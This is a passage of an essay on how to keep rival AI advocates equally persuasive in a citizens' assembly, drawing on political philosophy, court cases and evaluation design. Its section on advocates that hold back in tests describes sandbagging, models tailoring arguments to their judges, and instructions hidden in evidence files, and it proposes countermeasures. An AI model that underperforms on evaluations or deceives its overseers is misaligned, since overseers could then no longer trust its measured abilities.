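Equal effect is also ambiguous when residents don't start evenly divided. If 70 of 100 arrive in favour of the charge, advocates who move people equally leave the vote at 70. Advocates with an equal chance of winning each resident's vote would bring it down to 50, so 20 supporters would have to change sides.

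A floor requires each advocate to argue well enough that nothing important goes unsaid, but it doesn't limit how much more persuasive one advocate can be than the other. If A and B both reach the floor, the council can accept the vote even if the charge would get 76% with A arguing for it and 50% with B arguing for it. The council can't accept a debate in which both advocates fail to mention air quality, even if they are equally persuasive.

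The organisers could test whether the advocates met a minimum standard by showing residents the best accurate points each side missed and asking them to vote again. If hardly anyone changes their vote, the advocates probably covered what mattered to this audience. The test is imperfect because residents may overlook the importance of a point they hear only once, and because neither advocate can answer it.

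| Sense of parity | What must be equal or sufficient | Votes for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Equal inputs | Model, time, words and research budget | 64%; if the cases are evenly matched but A has special training, 76% with A on both sides and 50% with B |
| Equal skill | Win rate averaged over both positions | 64% |
| Equal effect | Influence on the audience | 50% |
| Floor | Coverage of the important points | 50% to 76%, depending on who argues which side |

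### Where influence comes from

Philosophers disagree about whether people in a democracy should have equal influence. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), distinguishes influence from impact. A person's impact is the difference they make through their own vote, while their influence also includes the difference they make by getting others to vote as they do. In the assembly, every resident has the same impact, one vote in 100, and the advocates have none, so persuasive parity concerns only influence.

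Dworkin argues that equal influence is not a worthwhile ideal. He imagines a society that distributes wealth fairly but in which some people still have more influence than others, perhaps because they spent more of their money on campaigning, studied harder so that others seek their advice, or lived so admirably that others trust them. Dworkin sees no reason to object to these differences. On his account, the political influence of a Rockefeller is objectionable because it comes from an unjust share of wealth.

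He also thinks that a limit on influence conflicts with moral conviction, for which "only truth counts". He writes that people who campaigned under such a limit would be performing a "pointless minuet of deference". This is a good argument against equal effect, which could require an advocate for the charge to hold back its best evidence on asthma to avoid winning by too much.

Dworkin's argument is weaker as an objection to equal skill. He defends citizens who act on their convictions, but an AI advocate argues for whichever side it is told to support. A campaign may have licensed the better model because its supporters cared more and gave more, which Dworkin would accept if everyone had started with a fair share of wealth. In a real city, the campaign may have been able to afford that model just because its supporters are richer.

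The political philosopher John Rawls drew a related distinction between talent and class. In a passage quoted in Fabienne Peter's *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*, he says that citizens who are "similarly gifted and motivated" should have roughly equal chances of influencing policy, whatever their economic and social class. Talent and money are at least partly separate among human speakers, since a poor citizen can speak brilliantly. But a campaign that uses AI advocates can buy the talent. If we allow unequal skill on the grounds that it is a natural gift, we may in practice be letting unequal wealth decide the vote.

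Habermas's ideal, the force of the better argument, makes influence depend on reasons. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* attributes a version of it to several deliberative democrats, who believe that public reasoning should come before a vote and that each speaker's influence should be proportional to the strength of their reasons. This rules out defining parity as equal effect, because stronger reasons should persuade people more. It also counts against a skill gap that lets one advocate win more votes than another with equally good reasons.

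But Habermas doesn't expect good arguments to prevail in every society. Fung, in *Deliberation Before The Revolution*, quotes him as saying that public debate can reach its full potential only among equal citizens who have escaped the barriers of class. Two equally skilled advocates can't create that equality. If the city's business owners have been complaining about the charge in the local paper for years and its bus passengers have never had a column, the residents will arrive with sympathies shaped by that difference.

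### Who has to be equal

In a 1997 essay that Peter discusses, the political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson argue for equal opportunity of political influence, which means that inequalities should give nobody an unfair advantage or disadvantage. This depends on people's capacities as well as their rights. Knight and Johnson list the capacity to form authentic preferences, the effective use of cultural resources, and basic cognitive abilities and skills.

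The blog post *Democracy and individual capacities* (2013) quotes a book's claim that each citizen must "be able to advance arguments that others might find persuasive". This sounds more like a minimum requirement than a demand for equal skill, because people can all be able to persuade others without being equally good at it. The post offers a similar reading, noting that not everyone has the eloquence of Martin Luther King.

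Knight and Johnson also criticise Rawls for assuming that citizens can make effective use of the resources they have. The same criticism applies to equal inputs. An extra hour of speaking time does little to help an advocate that can't identify which of its rival's claims to answer.

AI advocates could make up for some differences in people's ability to persuade. An AI advocate could put a hospital cleaner's objection to the charge as fluently as any business group could, even if she had never spoken in public. But she would be no better able to persuade the other residents once they began talking among themselves.

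She may not need fluent argument, either. Sanders (1997) is a well-known critique of deliberation. According to Scudder (2015), Sanders and the philosopher Iris Young both contend that requiring purely rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, and excludes groups who communicate in other ways, such as through emotional speech or rhetoric.

If they are right, two equally skilled advocates could still fail the cleaner. She might describe leaving home at half past four, before the first bus, and working out how many hours of her shift would go on paying the charge. Both systems might turn this into "a disproportionate effect on low-paid shift workers". Swapping the advocates wouldn't reveal the loss, because it would happen whichever system argued her side, and it would show up as a larger case advantage for the charge. A floor could deal with this better,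 provided that "nothing important" includes what the people affected say in their own words.

The political theorist Bernard Manin (2017) separates the people who argue from the people who decide. *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* describes an ancient form of deliberation in which speakers for opposed policies argued before an assembly, which then decided. The members probably also talked among themselves, but the main element was the clash between the speakers. Manin argues that free speech and a varied membership aren't enough to produce such a clash, so organisers should arrange it.

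Manin also warns against relying on discussion instead, arguing in *Comment promouvoir la deliberation democratique* that discussion in which participants answer one another can do harm even when everyone sticks to arguments. In *Deliberación y discusión* (Manin, 2005), he adds that presenting opposed arguments can make deliberation fairer as well as better informed.

An assembly with AI advocates fits this model closely. The residents mainly have to judge, so differences in their own speaking skill matter less than how well the advocates argue the two positions. Manin's principle supports a floor on the advocates' skill more directly than it supports equal skill, because residents can hear a real clash of arguments even if one advocate is somewhat better.

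The floor would have to require a constructive case as well as criticism. Niesen (2025), in a *Book Review* of Manin's *La délibération politique*, points out that a devil's advocate looks for defects in a preferred position and doesn't offer a constructive alternative, so listening to one is not the same as hearing the other side. If the advocate against the charge found ten mistakes in the traffic forecast, it would be a good devil's advocate, but to reach the floor it would also have to explain why the city would be better off without the charge.

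### The difficulty with a floor

Someone has to decide which points are important, and this creates what Peter calls the political egalitarian's dilemma. In her account, a weak standard of political equality gives everyone the same general-purpose means, such as rights and a basic income, but may leave some people unable to take part as equals. A strong standard also considers whether people can use those means effectively, but this requires many judgements about what people need, made before the public has discussed them.

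Peter's example is education. Suppose a government decides that citizens need a certain educational programme before they can take part in public debate as equals. Minorities then find it harder to argue in that debate that the programme is culturally biased, because the government has treated it as a condition of the debate.

Equal inputs is a weak standard in this sense, and its drawback is that both advocates get 300 words whether or not they can use them well. A floor is a strong standard. Before the assembly meets, the organisers might list air quality, journey times, shop revenue and the cost to low-paid workers as the important points. If a resident's main worry is what the council will do with the camera footage, the organisers have already decided that it is a minor issue.

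Equal skill largely avoids this dilemma. It measures how effectively the advocates use their resources, as a strong standard does, but compares them with each other instead of with a list of important points. Organisers still have to choose the test's audience and rules, which can affect the result.

Peter considers whether treating the conditions of deliberation as provisional, and themselves open to deliberation, offers a way out. She agrees that people should be able to debate them. The council could apply this to the floor by letting residents add to the list and call the advocates back to discuss the additions. This would help with the camera footage if at least one resident thought of it.

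### Does equal skill penalise good reasoning?

If one advocate is more persuasive because it reasons better, making the contest more equal could lead to a worse decision. Suppose A discovers that the council's traffic forecast counts some journeys twice, a mistake B would never have noticed. If the council matches the advocates by replacing A with a second copy of B, the residents won't learn of the mistake.

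Estlund (2000) raises a general objection of this kind to equalising political influence. His concern is epistemic, that is, about how likely people are to reach good decisions. In Peter's summary, Estlund thinks theorists put too much emphasis on political equality and too little on "political quality". Méndez (2014), in *Equal Opportunity and Good Democratic Outcomes*, similarly argues that better outcomes require some participants to have more influence than others.

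One reply is that a campaign's skill at persuasion, whether it comes from hired people or an AI system, is not a reason for or against the charge, so nobody should vote for a position because its supporters could afford a better system. The double counting is a reason to doubt the forecast, and it would be just as good a reason if B had found it. A's discovery of it shows only that A is good at checking forecasts.

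When just one campaign has A, the residents also get the benefit of A's reasoning only where it suits that campaign. If the double counting makes traffic look worse than it is, A will reveal the mistake when it argues against the charge but may keep quiet about it when it argues in favour.

This reply works better for some kinds of skill than for others. A system that writes faster than its rival, or finds a catchier way to say the same thing, gives the residents no further reason to agree with it. But much of an advocate's skill lies in finding evidence and noticing mistakes, and if the council removes that skill, the residents lose reasons too.

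The council can avoid most of this loss by giving each side a copy of A, the stronger advocate. In the simple model, two copies of A and two copies of B both give the charge 64%, but only the copies of A will find the double counting. Organisers couldn't do this with human advocates because they couldn't copy the best speaker.

Estlund's objection is harder to answer if one side can't have A, because the council must then choose between two equally weak advocates and an unequal pair that gives the residents more to think about. The better choice probably depends on how A wins its extra votes. The residents may be better off with the unequal pair if A wins them by finding mistakes that B can acknowledge or explain, but they would learn more from an even contest if A wins them by making so many claims that B can't answer them all.

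### Equality of arms

Courts have had to decide how much inequality between two sides is acceptable. European human rights law calls the relevant principle equality of arms and treats it as part of the right to a fair hearing. It does not require equally able lawyers, and judges can apply it without deciding who should have won.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993) concerned a company that said its bank had orally agreed to lend it more money. Only the company's managing director and the bank's branch manager had attended the meeting where this was said to have happened. The Dutch courts let the branch manager testify but not the director. Under Dutch law at the time, nobody could be a witness in their own case, and the courts treated the director as if he were the company.

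The same rule applied to both sides, but it barred only one of the two people who knew what had happened from testifying. The European court found this unfair by five votes to four. It held that each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, under conditions that don't put it at a "substantial disadvantage" to its opponent. Two of the dissenting judges, Bernhardt and Pekkanen, took equality of arms to mean equal chances and possibilities, and saw no violation. The problem with equal inputs, as the majority's decision illustrates, is that identical rules can still leave one side much worse off.

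The company also asked for compensation, assuming it would have won if its director had testified. The European court refused because his testimony might only have given the Dutch judges two contradictory accounts, and it said it wasn't its role to choose between them. The court could therefore find that the contest had been unfair without saying who would have won a fair one.

The inequality was much greater in the libel case behind *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2005. McDonald's had sued two campaigners, Helen Steel and David Morris, over a leaflet that criticised the company. Steel earned at most £65 a week from part-time bar work, and Morris was an unwaged single parent. English law offered no legal aid for defamation cases. McDonald's had a team of specialist lawyers and spent an estimated £10 million or more. The trial took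 313 court days and involved 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents.

Steel and Morris did surprisingly well. They proved that several of the leaflet's claims were true, and volunteer lawyers occasionally helped them. The English judges also gave them a lot of latitude, for instance by rephrasing their questions to witnesses. The European court still found the trial unfair because, in a case this complex, occasional help and latitude from the judges could not replace an experienced lawyer who knew the case and stayed with it throughout.

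The court said that states need not use public money to ensure "total equality of arms", as long as neither side is at a substantial disadvantage. So it didn't require that Steel and Morris have lawyers as good as McDonald's. Whether someone needs legal aid depends on what is at stake, how complex the case is and how well they can represent themselves. In an earlier case, the court decided that a journalist named McVicar didn't need it because he was well educated, had to prove one main allegation and faced a trial of just over two weeks. States can also choose other remedies, such as simplifying the procedure.

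Equality of arms therefore lies between a floor and equal skill. Like a floor, it requires each side to be able to present its case properly. But it also depends on how the two sides compare, so an advocate that covers every important point could still be at a substantial disadvantage if its rival were far better.

The court has given no figure for a substantial disadvantage, so organisers would have to judge for themselves whether A's 100-point lead counts as one. The lead raises the vote for the charge from 64% to 76%. It would matter more if the two cases were evenly matched, because it could then decide the result. The court's three considerations suggest a strict standard for the congestion debate, since the forecasts are complex, the decision would be expensive to reverse, and B might not be able to answer A.

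A legal minimum can still leave large differences. Every defendant in the Philadelphia murder cases that Anderson and Heaton studied had a lawyer, yet the kind of lawyer greatly affected the outcome. Those cases didn't fall under European law, but they show that guaranteeing each side only a competent-looking advocate may not achieve much.

An assembly also has reason to set the floor higher than a court does. A court protects a party's right to present their own case, and that party suffers much of the harm if they present it badly. In the congestion debate, poor advocacy harms everyone who has to live with the decision, including people who had no part in choosing the advocate.

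### How much advantage does a case deserve?

After the council matches the advocates' skill, the charge still wins 64% of the verdicts, and there is no neutral way to tell whether it deserves to. The swap can measure skill because either advocate can argue either position, but there is no equivalent test of merit. The council could try out a cheaper charge or a smaller zone, but this would show only which version the residents found more convincing.

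A panel of experts could check the factual claims, but it would also have to weigh cleaner air against the cost to low-paid workers. If the council already trusted a panel to do that, it would have little need for an assembly.

The council could instead compare the result with the vote of a second assembly that had several months, many advocates and every document it asked for. This would probably remove the advantage of a catchy slogan, but it might not correct a widespread prejudice or a mistake that all the advocates shared. If the council believed the second assembly had reached the right answer, it would make sense to adopt that answer rather than use it to adjust the first debate.

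Dworkin's distinction between preference-sensitive and preference-insensitive political decisions explains why the disagreement is so deep. The right choice in a preference-sensitive decision depends partly on what people want. If a city can build either a baseball stadium or an ice hockey rink, and the aim is to build whichever people would use more, a majority vote is a good way to choose. Whether to allow capital punishment is a preference-insensitive decision, so the fact that most people support it is no argument that it is right.

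The congestion charge can be seen as either kind of decision. If the question is what sort of city centre people would enjoy, the residents' liking for quiet streets is part of the case for the charge, and any advantage that comes from it is deserved. But the number of residents who like quiet streets is irrelevant to whether it is just to make low-paid workers pay to reach their jobs. Two fair-minded organisers could therefore disagree about how much of the 64% to accept. The advocates might disagree too, since one would benefit from talking about justice and the other from talking about what most people want.

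Equal effect assumes that neither side deserves any advantage, so it is not a neutral compromise between these views. An organiser who aimed for 55% or 80% would make the same kind of judgement with a different number. Equal skill requires no such number, although it leaves in place any undeserved advantage that one side's case has. Organisers can still correct a false rumour or allow more time for a complicated argument, because they can justify those changes without knowing what the vote ought to be.

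## Can persuasive parity be enforced?

The organisers of an assembly can make rival AI advocates roughly equal in skill, because they control the computers, the speaking time and the venue. Giving both sides a copy of the same strong model removes most of the difference at little expense. Proving that two different advocates are equally persuasive is far more expensive, because it takes hundreds of recruits for each topic and has to be repeated whenever a developer updates a model. Hardly any of these rules would work in an open campaign, where nobody controls who speaks or who listens.

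### The same model for every side

The council can require both campaigns to use one model and run it on the council's account. Both sides then have equal inputs and, averaged over both positions, equal skill. If the council picks the best model available, residents lose no good arguments.

A campaign can still gain an edge through its instructions and any extra training, which can matter more than the choice of model. The council could therefore write one set of instructions for both sides and let each campaign submit only a file of evidence. The campaigns would then compete on research, which residents have reason to value. A campaign might slip instructions into its file, such as a request to repeat a slogan in every reply, so the council should let each side read the other's file first.

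A shared model may also lean towards one position. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared how 11 models handled opposite sides of the same topics. The imbalances found in grading favoured the "pro" side 11.5 times as often as the "con" side, and all 11 models showed this pattern. The models also hedged more when arguing the con side and refused to argue it 2.86 times as often, although most of the refusals came from three models. The imbalance was concentrated in three topics, so the organisers would need to test whether it affects congestion charging.

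The language of the debate matters too. In the same study, changing the language of a prompt moved a model's neutral point by 0.284 score units, compared with 0.085 for changing the model. An assembly that met in both Welsh and English might therefore get a different contest in each language, even with the same model.

### Caps on words, speed and computation

Caps also help equalize inputs. They should narrow any gap that comes from one advocate flooding the residents with claims. The best evidence is that AI lost its whole lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed. But caps don't help an advocate that picks the wrong arguments.

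That experiment shows how an advocate can adapt to a cap. The slowed AI wrote slightly shorter messages than the debaters (55 words against 59), but its conversations ran longer (6.4 turns against 4.7), so it wrote about 350 words per conversation to their 280. It also made roughly one checkable claim every 29 words, compared with one every 52 for the unrestricted AI, so the restrictions cut its words by about 82% but its claims by only 68%.

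The council should therefore cap total words as well as message length. If it is worried about claim density, it could also limit each advocate to a numbered list of 12 claims. Advocates would then have a reason to bundle several claims into one item, and someone would have to decide whether "Traffic, asthma and bus delays fell in all six cities" counts as one claim or 18.

A cap on computation might limit how many drafts an advocate writes before choosing one. The organisers can enforce this on their own computers, but a campaign can do its computing beforehand by training a model on thousands of practice debates about road pricing. The organisers could rule this out by requiring campaigns to use a model released before the council announced the question.

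### Rotating the models

If the organisers have two different models, they can rotate them across positions without having to measure either model's skill. They could put 50 residents in one room, where A argues for the charge and B against, and 50 in another, where the models swap. In the running example, A is 100 Elo points more skilled and the charge has a case advantage of 100 points. The charge would get 38 votes in the first room and 25 in the second. The total of 63 is almost the same as the 64 it would get with equally skilled advocates.

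Rotation also limits the damage from a model with a hidden leaning. In the earlier example, the cases were evenly matched and A was specially trained to argue for the charge. The charge would get 76 votes if A argued both sides, but 63 if A and B rotated. If four suppliers' models took equal turns on each side and only A had the leaning, the charge would get about 56 or 57. The improvement depends on the other models not sharing A's leaning.

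Rotating the advocates between sides fails if each campaign brings its own, because a campaign would have an incentive to make its system argue badly for the other side. The organisers need to choose both models and give the campaigns no access to the models' instructions.

### Testing and matching advocates

If the campaigns insist on different advocates, the council can compare their skill directly by having them debate before a separate panel of lay people. The advocates switch sides between debates, and each panel member judges only one debate. The council can then accept only pairs that are close in skill.

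The difficulty is the number of recruits. Suppose the council wants to notice when one advocate wins 55% of verdicts, averaged over both positions, instead of 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of flagging an equal pair and wants an 80% chance of catching an unequal one. The number of independent judgments it needs is:

n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, detecting small gaps requires very large samples.

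| Win rate to detect | Skill gap in Elo points, with evenly matched cases | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 64% | 100 | 100 |

To check two advocates for an assembly of 100, the council would have to recruit 780 people, nearly eight times as many as will decide the question. If each recruit spent half an hour at £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary persuaders, the test would cost about £4,700 in wages. The council could afford that once, but Chen and colleagues found that an advocate's persuasiveness depends on the combination of model, prompt and issue, so a certificate for one combination is little evidence about another. Testing ten topics after each of four model updates a year would take 31,200 judgments and cost about £187,000. Comparing four suppliers' models with one another would multiply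 that cost by six, because there are six pairs to test.

Three things can push the number higher:

- **Shared debates.** If ten recruits hear each debate and their reactions are even slightly correlated (0.1), the council needs about 1,480 judgments instead of 780.
- **Lopsided topics.** When one position has a case advantage of 400 points, a skill gap of 35 points changes few verdicts. The better advocate's average win rate is then less than 52%, and detecting it takes about 2,350 judgments.
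- **Positive proof.** Finding no significant difference doesn't show that two advocates are equal. Showing that the gap is below five percentage points takes about 860 judgments, even when the true gap is zero.

A campaign can also keep resubmitting a 55% advocate, which has a one-in-five chance of escaping detection each time. If the council allows three attempts, the advocate has about a 49% chance of passing at least once. The council should allow only one attempt or combine the results of all attempts.

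AI judges would be much cheaper. Using an AI judge, Carro and colleagues found significant differences between all six pairs of their models from 185 decisive trials. But AI judges and people don't always rank advocates alike. Anthropic reported a similar limit in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, where it called a test of the model's ability to run influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. AI judges could still screen out badly mismatched pairs before the council pays for a human panel.

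### What developers' even-handedness tests measure

Developers already publish tests of political balance, and a council might want to use those instead. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked a model for the same kind of help from two opposing political perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model scores badly if, for example, it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

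Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%.

These scores can't be used to match advocates from different suppliers. The test compares a model's two answers only with each other, so a model that argues both sides equally weakly gets an excellent score. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are only two points apart on even-handedness, yet Claude was much more persuasive in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

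The test is more relevant to a council that plans to use one model for both sides, since it checks for leanings that would make the model argue one side better. But no audience hears the answers, so the test doesn't show whether two essays of equal depth are equally persuasive. The model gives one reply to each short prompt and faces no opponent. The prompts are mainly about American politics, and the score is an average over all pairs, which could hide a strong leaning on road pricing. Anthropic also ran Claude with the instructions it uses on its own website, whereas an advocate would have different ones.

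Graders don't always agree on what counts as balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs of answers, while human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. An advocate that gave the residents such an answer would lose the debate.

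OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from various political angles. It grades the answers for five kinds of bias. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of bias. But one of the five kinds, one-sided coverage, counts only when the user hasn't asked for one side. An advocate is always instructed to argue one side, so its one-sided coverage would never count as bias.

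People's own impressions can differ from these results. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A council could extend this idea from perception to persuasion by showing each of a model's paired arguments for and against the charge to randomly chosen people and comparing how far opinions move.

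### Advocates that hold back in the test

Any rule that penalises a strong test result gives a campaign a reason to make its advocate perform badly. If advocate A hides its 100-point advantage over B during testing, the council will pair them as equals. A can then argue at full strength before the residents and win 64% of verdicts on an evenly balanced question. A campaign could do this by adding a line to the advocate's instructions, or by submitting an older model for testing and replacing it later.

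The model might also underperform without being told to, if it can recognise a test. AI researchers call this sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no instance of it in Mythos 5.1, but the company also ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Models already adjust openly to their judges. When Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge whose views conflicted with its own, the model often chose to defend the judge's preferred side.

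The organisers can discourage advocates from holding back in the test by using the same debates for the test and the assembly. They could have the advocates produce 40 written debates under identical conditions, show them all to the test panel, and then draw by lot the ones that the residents will read. An advocate that held back in the test would then probably be holding back in the assembly too. This doesn't work for live questions from residents, but the organisers could keep records of the answers and check afterwards whether an advocate made far more claims than it had in testing.

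### Slowing the stronger advocate

If a test shows that A is better than B, the council can handicap A with a tighter word limit, slower replies or fewer drafts. It can aim for equal skill by setting the handicap so that each advocate wins half the debates overall when they swap sides, or for equal effect by increasing the handicap until the vote is even.

Handicapping the stronger side sounds like a pure loss of information, but an economic model shows how it can leave voters better informed. Gul and Pesendorfer (2012), in *The War of Information*, study two parties with opposite interests that pay to inform voters. Zhou (2023), in *Collective Sampling*, restates the model in a form that is easy to follow with the congestion charge:

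1. The residents start 50% confident that the charge is the better policy, and they will choose whichever side looks better when the campaign ends.
2. The side that is behind pays for more information, which may raise or lower the residents' confidence in it. The side that is ahead has no reason to pay.
3. Each side decides in advance how far behind it is willing to fall before it gives up. A side with lower costs holds out longer.
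4. If one side is going to hold out longer, the other is less likely to win by spending more, so it gives up sooner.
5. Raising one side's cost therefore makes that side supply less information and its rival supply more.

The effect runs in this direction in both Zhou's derivation and Gul and Pesendorfer's 2010 working paper. The abstract of the working paper's published version reverses it, apparently by mistake.

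The campaign ends as soon as either side gives up, so a side that gives up easily cuts short what the residents learn. Let *a* be how far confidence in the charge can fall below 50% before its advocate gives up, and *b* how far it can rise above 50% before the opposing advocate does. The residents' chance of choosing the better policy works out as:

chance of choosing correctly = 1/2 + 2ab/(a + b)

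The smaller of the two distances matters most. If the opposing advocate gives up at once, *b* is zero and the residents do no better than a coin toss, however much the other advocate was willing to spend.

One solution of the model starts with a very unequal pair, in which the advocate for the charge pays only 4% of what its rival pays for the same amount of information.

| Costs | Advocate for the charge gives up at | Advocate against gives up at | Residents choose correctly | Average length of campaign |
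|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | 5% confidence in the charge | 55% | 59% | 1 |
| Stronger side's cost raised to about 60% of its rival's | 32% | 60% | 63% | 0.5 |
| Weaker side's cost cut to match the stronger side's | 9% | 91% | 91% | 6.6 |

In the first row, the charge wins 90% of the time because its opponent gives up quickly. Raising the stronger side's cost gives residents less information overall, but they choose more accurately because more of that information comes from the side they had barely heard.

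The gain depends entirely on how B responds. If B still gave up at 55% after the council burdened A, the residents would choose correctly only 58% of the time, slightly less often than before. This could easily happen in an assembly. An AI advocate with a fixed number of words will probably use them all whatever its rival does, because writing more takes almost no effort. Slowing A would then remove some of A's arguments without adding any of B's.

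A burden can also be too heavy. In the example, raising the stronger side's cost to match its rival's lowers accuracy from 63% to 62%, and raising the cost further lowers accuracy even more. If the two sides start with equal costs, any burden lowers accuracy.

The model also assumes that information is reliable and that voters interpret it correctly. False claims persuade real listeners about as much as true ones do, so extra material from the weaker side may not make them better informed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that even reliable information can hurt most voters. Suppose a third of residents always support the charge, and its revenue will improve buses in either the north or the south of the city. If nobody knows which, residents of both areas expect to lose and vote it down. Once the advocates reveal that the north will get the buses, northerners vote for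 the charge because they gain slightly, and it passes even though southerners lose heavily. Since either area could have been the one to lose, people in both would have done better on average without the information.

The main objection to a handicap is that it makes the contest more equal by making the better advocate worse. If the handicap slowed A down, A might never mention the double counting in the traffic forecast. A handicap that only reduces how much A says, such as a limit on minor claims, would be easier to accept than one that limits A's research or its choice of what to say.

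### Helping the weaker advocate

The last row of the table supports strengthening the weaker side instead. When both sides can inform the residents as easily as the stronger side could at first, the residents choose correctly 91% of the time, but the campaign lasts more than six times as long. An assembly that has only a weekend may not have time for this, which is the best argument for limiting the stronger side.

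Helping the weaker side serves a minimum standard of advocacy as well as equal skill, since it makes it less likely that something important goes unsaid. Some kinds of help do little. Eight hours of coaching gave elite debaters no clear gain, and a summary of the real lawyers' arguments left most of the gap between AI lawyers in place. With AI advocates, the council has a simpler option: it can offer the weaker side a copy of the stronger model. It could also pay for research that a campaign can't afford, such as interviews with night-shift workers.

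A campaign could pretend to be weak to get public money. The council can avoid this by offering both sides the same model and research budget. A side that already has them gains little from the offer.

### Accuracy rules and fact-checking

Under an accuracy rule, an advocate must attach a source to each factual claim, and the organisers correct or strike out claims that fail a check. This helps meet the minimum requirement that residents can weigh the important points, which they can't do if the facts are invented. The rule makes the advocates more equally persuasive only when the stronger one's advantage comes from false claims.

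The organisers can't rely on the models to be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do, when it judges the harm to be low. A campaign might well persuade a model that an overly optimistic figure for shop revenue is harmless.

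Checking every claim would take about 12 hours if two unrestricted advocates made 37 claims each and each claim took ten minutes to check. Random checks are faster and work well against an advocate that often invents claims. If 10 of an advocate's 37 claims are false and the organisers check five at random, they have an 81% chance of catching at least one. If only one claim is false, they have a 14% chance of catching it, even though it might decide the vote.

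Letting each advocate choose some of its rival's claims for checking would help guard against a single decisive lie. To discourage frivolous challenges, an advocate could lose one of its remaining challenges whenever a claim it challenged turns out to be true. Challenges favour the more skilled advocate, which will be better at spotting errors, so the organisers should keep some random checks.

An advocate can comply with all of this and still mislead. It can cite the six cities where a charge worked and omit the four where it didn't, or move from facts to forecasts that nobody can check yet.

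### Questions from residents or an examiner

Questions can draw out what an advocate has left unsaid, so they also help advocates meet a minimum standard. The evidence that they work is weak, since questioning the debaters didn't make judges more accurate in Khan and colleagues' study.

A neutral examiner who knows the subject might do better than residents, because an expert can ask about the four missing cities. Researchers don't seem to have tested this with AI advocates. The examiner could put the same questions to both sides and require a direct answer, such as a number or a yes or no, before any explanation. That would make it easier to notice when an advocate speaks fluently but avoids the question.

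The examiner would also have a lot of power. Ten questions about low-paid workers and one about air quality would tilt the debate while appearing fair. Both campaigns should therefore see the list of topics and be able to add to it, and residents should be able to ask their own questions. An AI examiner from the same supplier as the advocates would be a poor choice, since it may share their mistakes.

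### Who would enforce the rules

The council is poorly placed to enforce parity, because it may want the revenue from the charge. The company that supplies the model is also poorly placed. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides have equal access to the best AI, power may pass to the companies that build it, which can decide what positions their models will argue for.

Developers already make those decisions when they train their models. Anthropic says that Claude should provide the best case for "most viewpoints" if asked, which leaves the company to decide the exceptions. It has also trained models on a trait that includes avoiding rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views. In its published tests, however, it treats requests for campaign content as legitimate. None of this shows an intention to favour a side, but a supplier that wanted to could train its model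 to argue slightly worse for one position, and both copies would have that flaw in the debate.

A government that defines neutrality for AI advocates could define it to suit its own side in the next vote. In July 2025, a US executive order was meant to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use, but Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it wasn't clear how companies could comply.

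An independent body with observers from both campaigns seems the most promising arrangement. The observers would need to see the instructions, the evidence files and the full record of each debate, much as party observers watch a vote count. They would also need to confirm that nobody had changed the model after testing, which is hard when it runs on the supplier's computers. A model that anyone can download is easier to check, because the organisers can keep one copy and use it throughout. Keeping the copy fixed doesn't reveal bias from its original training, so the body would still need to rotate models from different suppliers or compare them with human advocates.

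In an open campaign, this body could control almost nothing. It couldn't make both sides use the same model or limit the more persuasive side to 300 words, because supporters could run their own advocates, some of them on a laptop. Voters would hear more from one side than the other, and many would hear only one. A limit on how persuasively people may campaign would also restrict citizens' own political speech.

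Some weaker rules are possible. A law can require campaigns to disclose that a voter is talking to an AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Suppliers can ban deceptive campaigns, as Anthropic does, but only on their own systems. The council could also put a matched pair of advocates on its website, with the same model, word limits and fact-checking as in an assembly. Voters who used the site would get a fair contest, but they could still hear a more persuasive advocate elsewhere.
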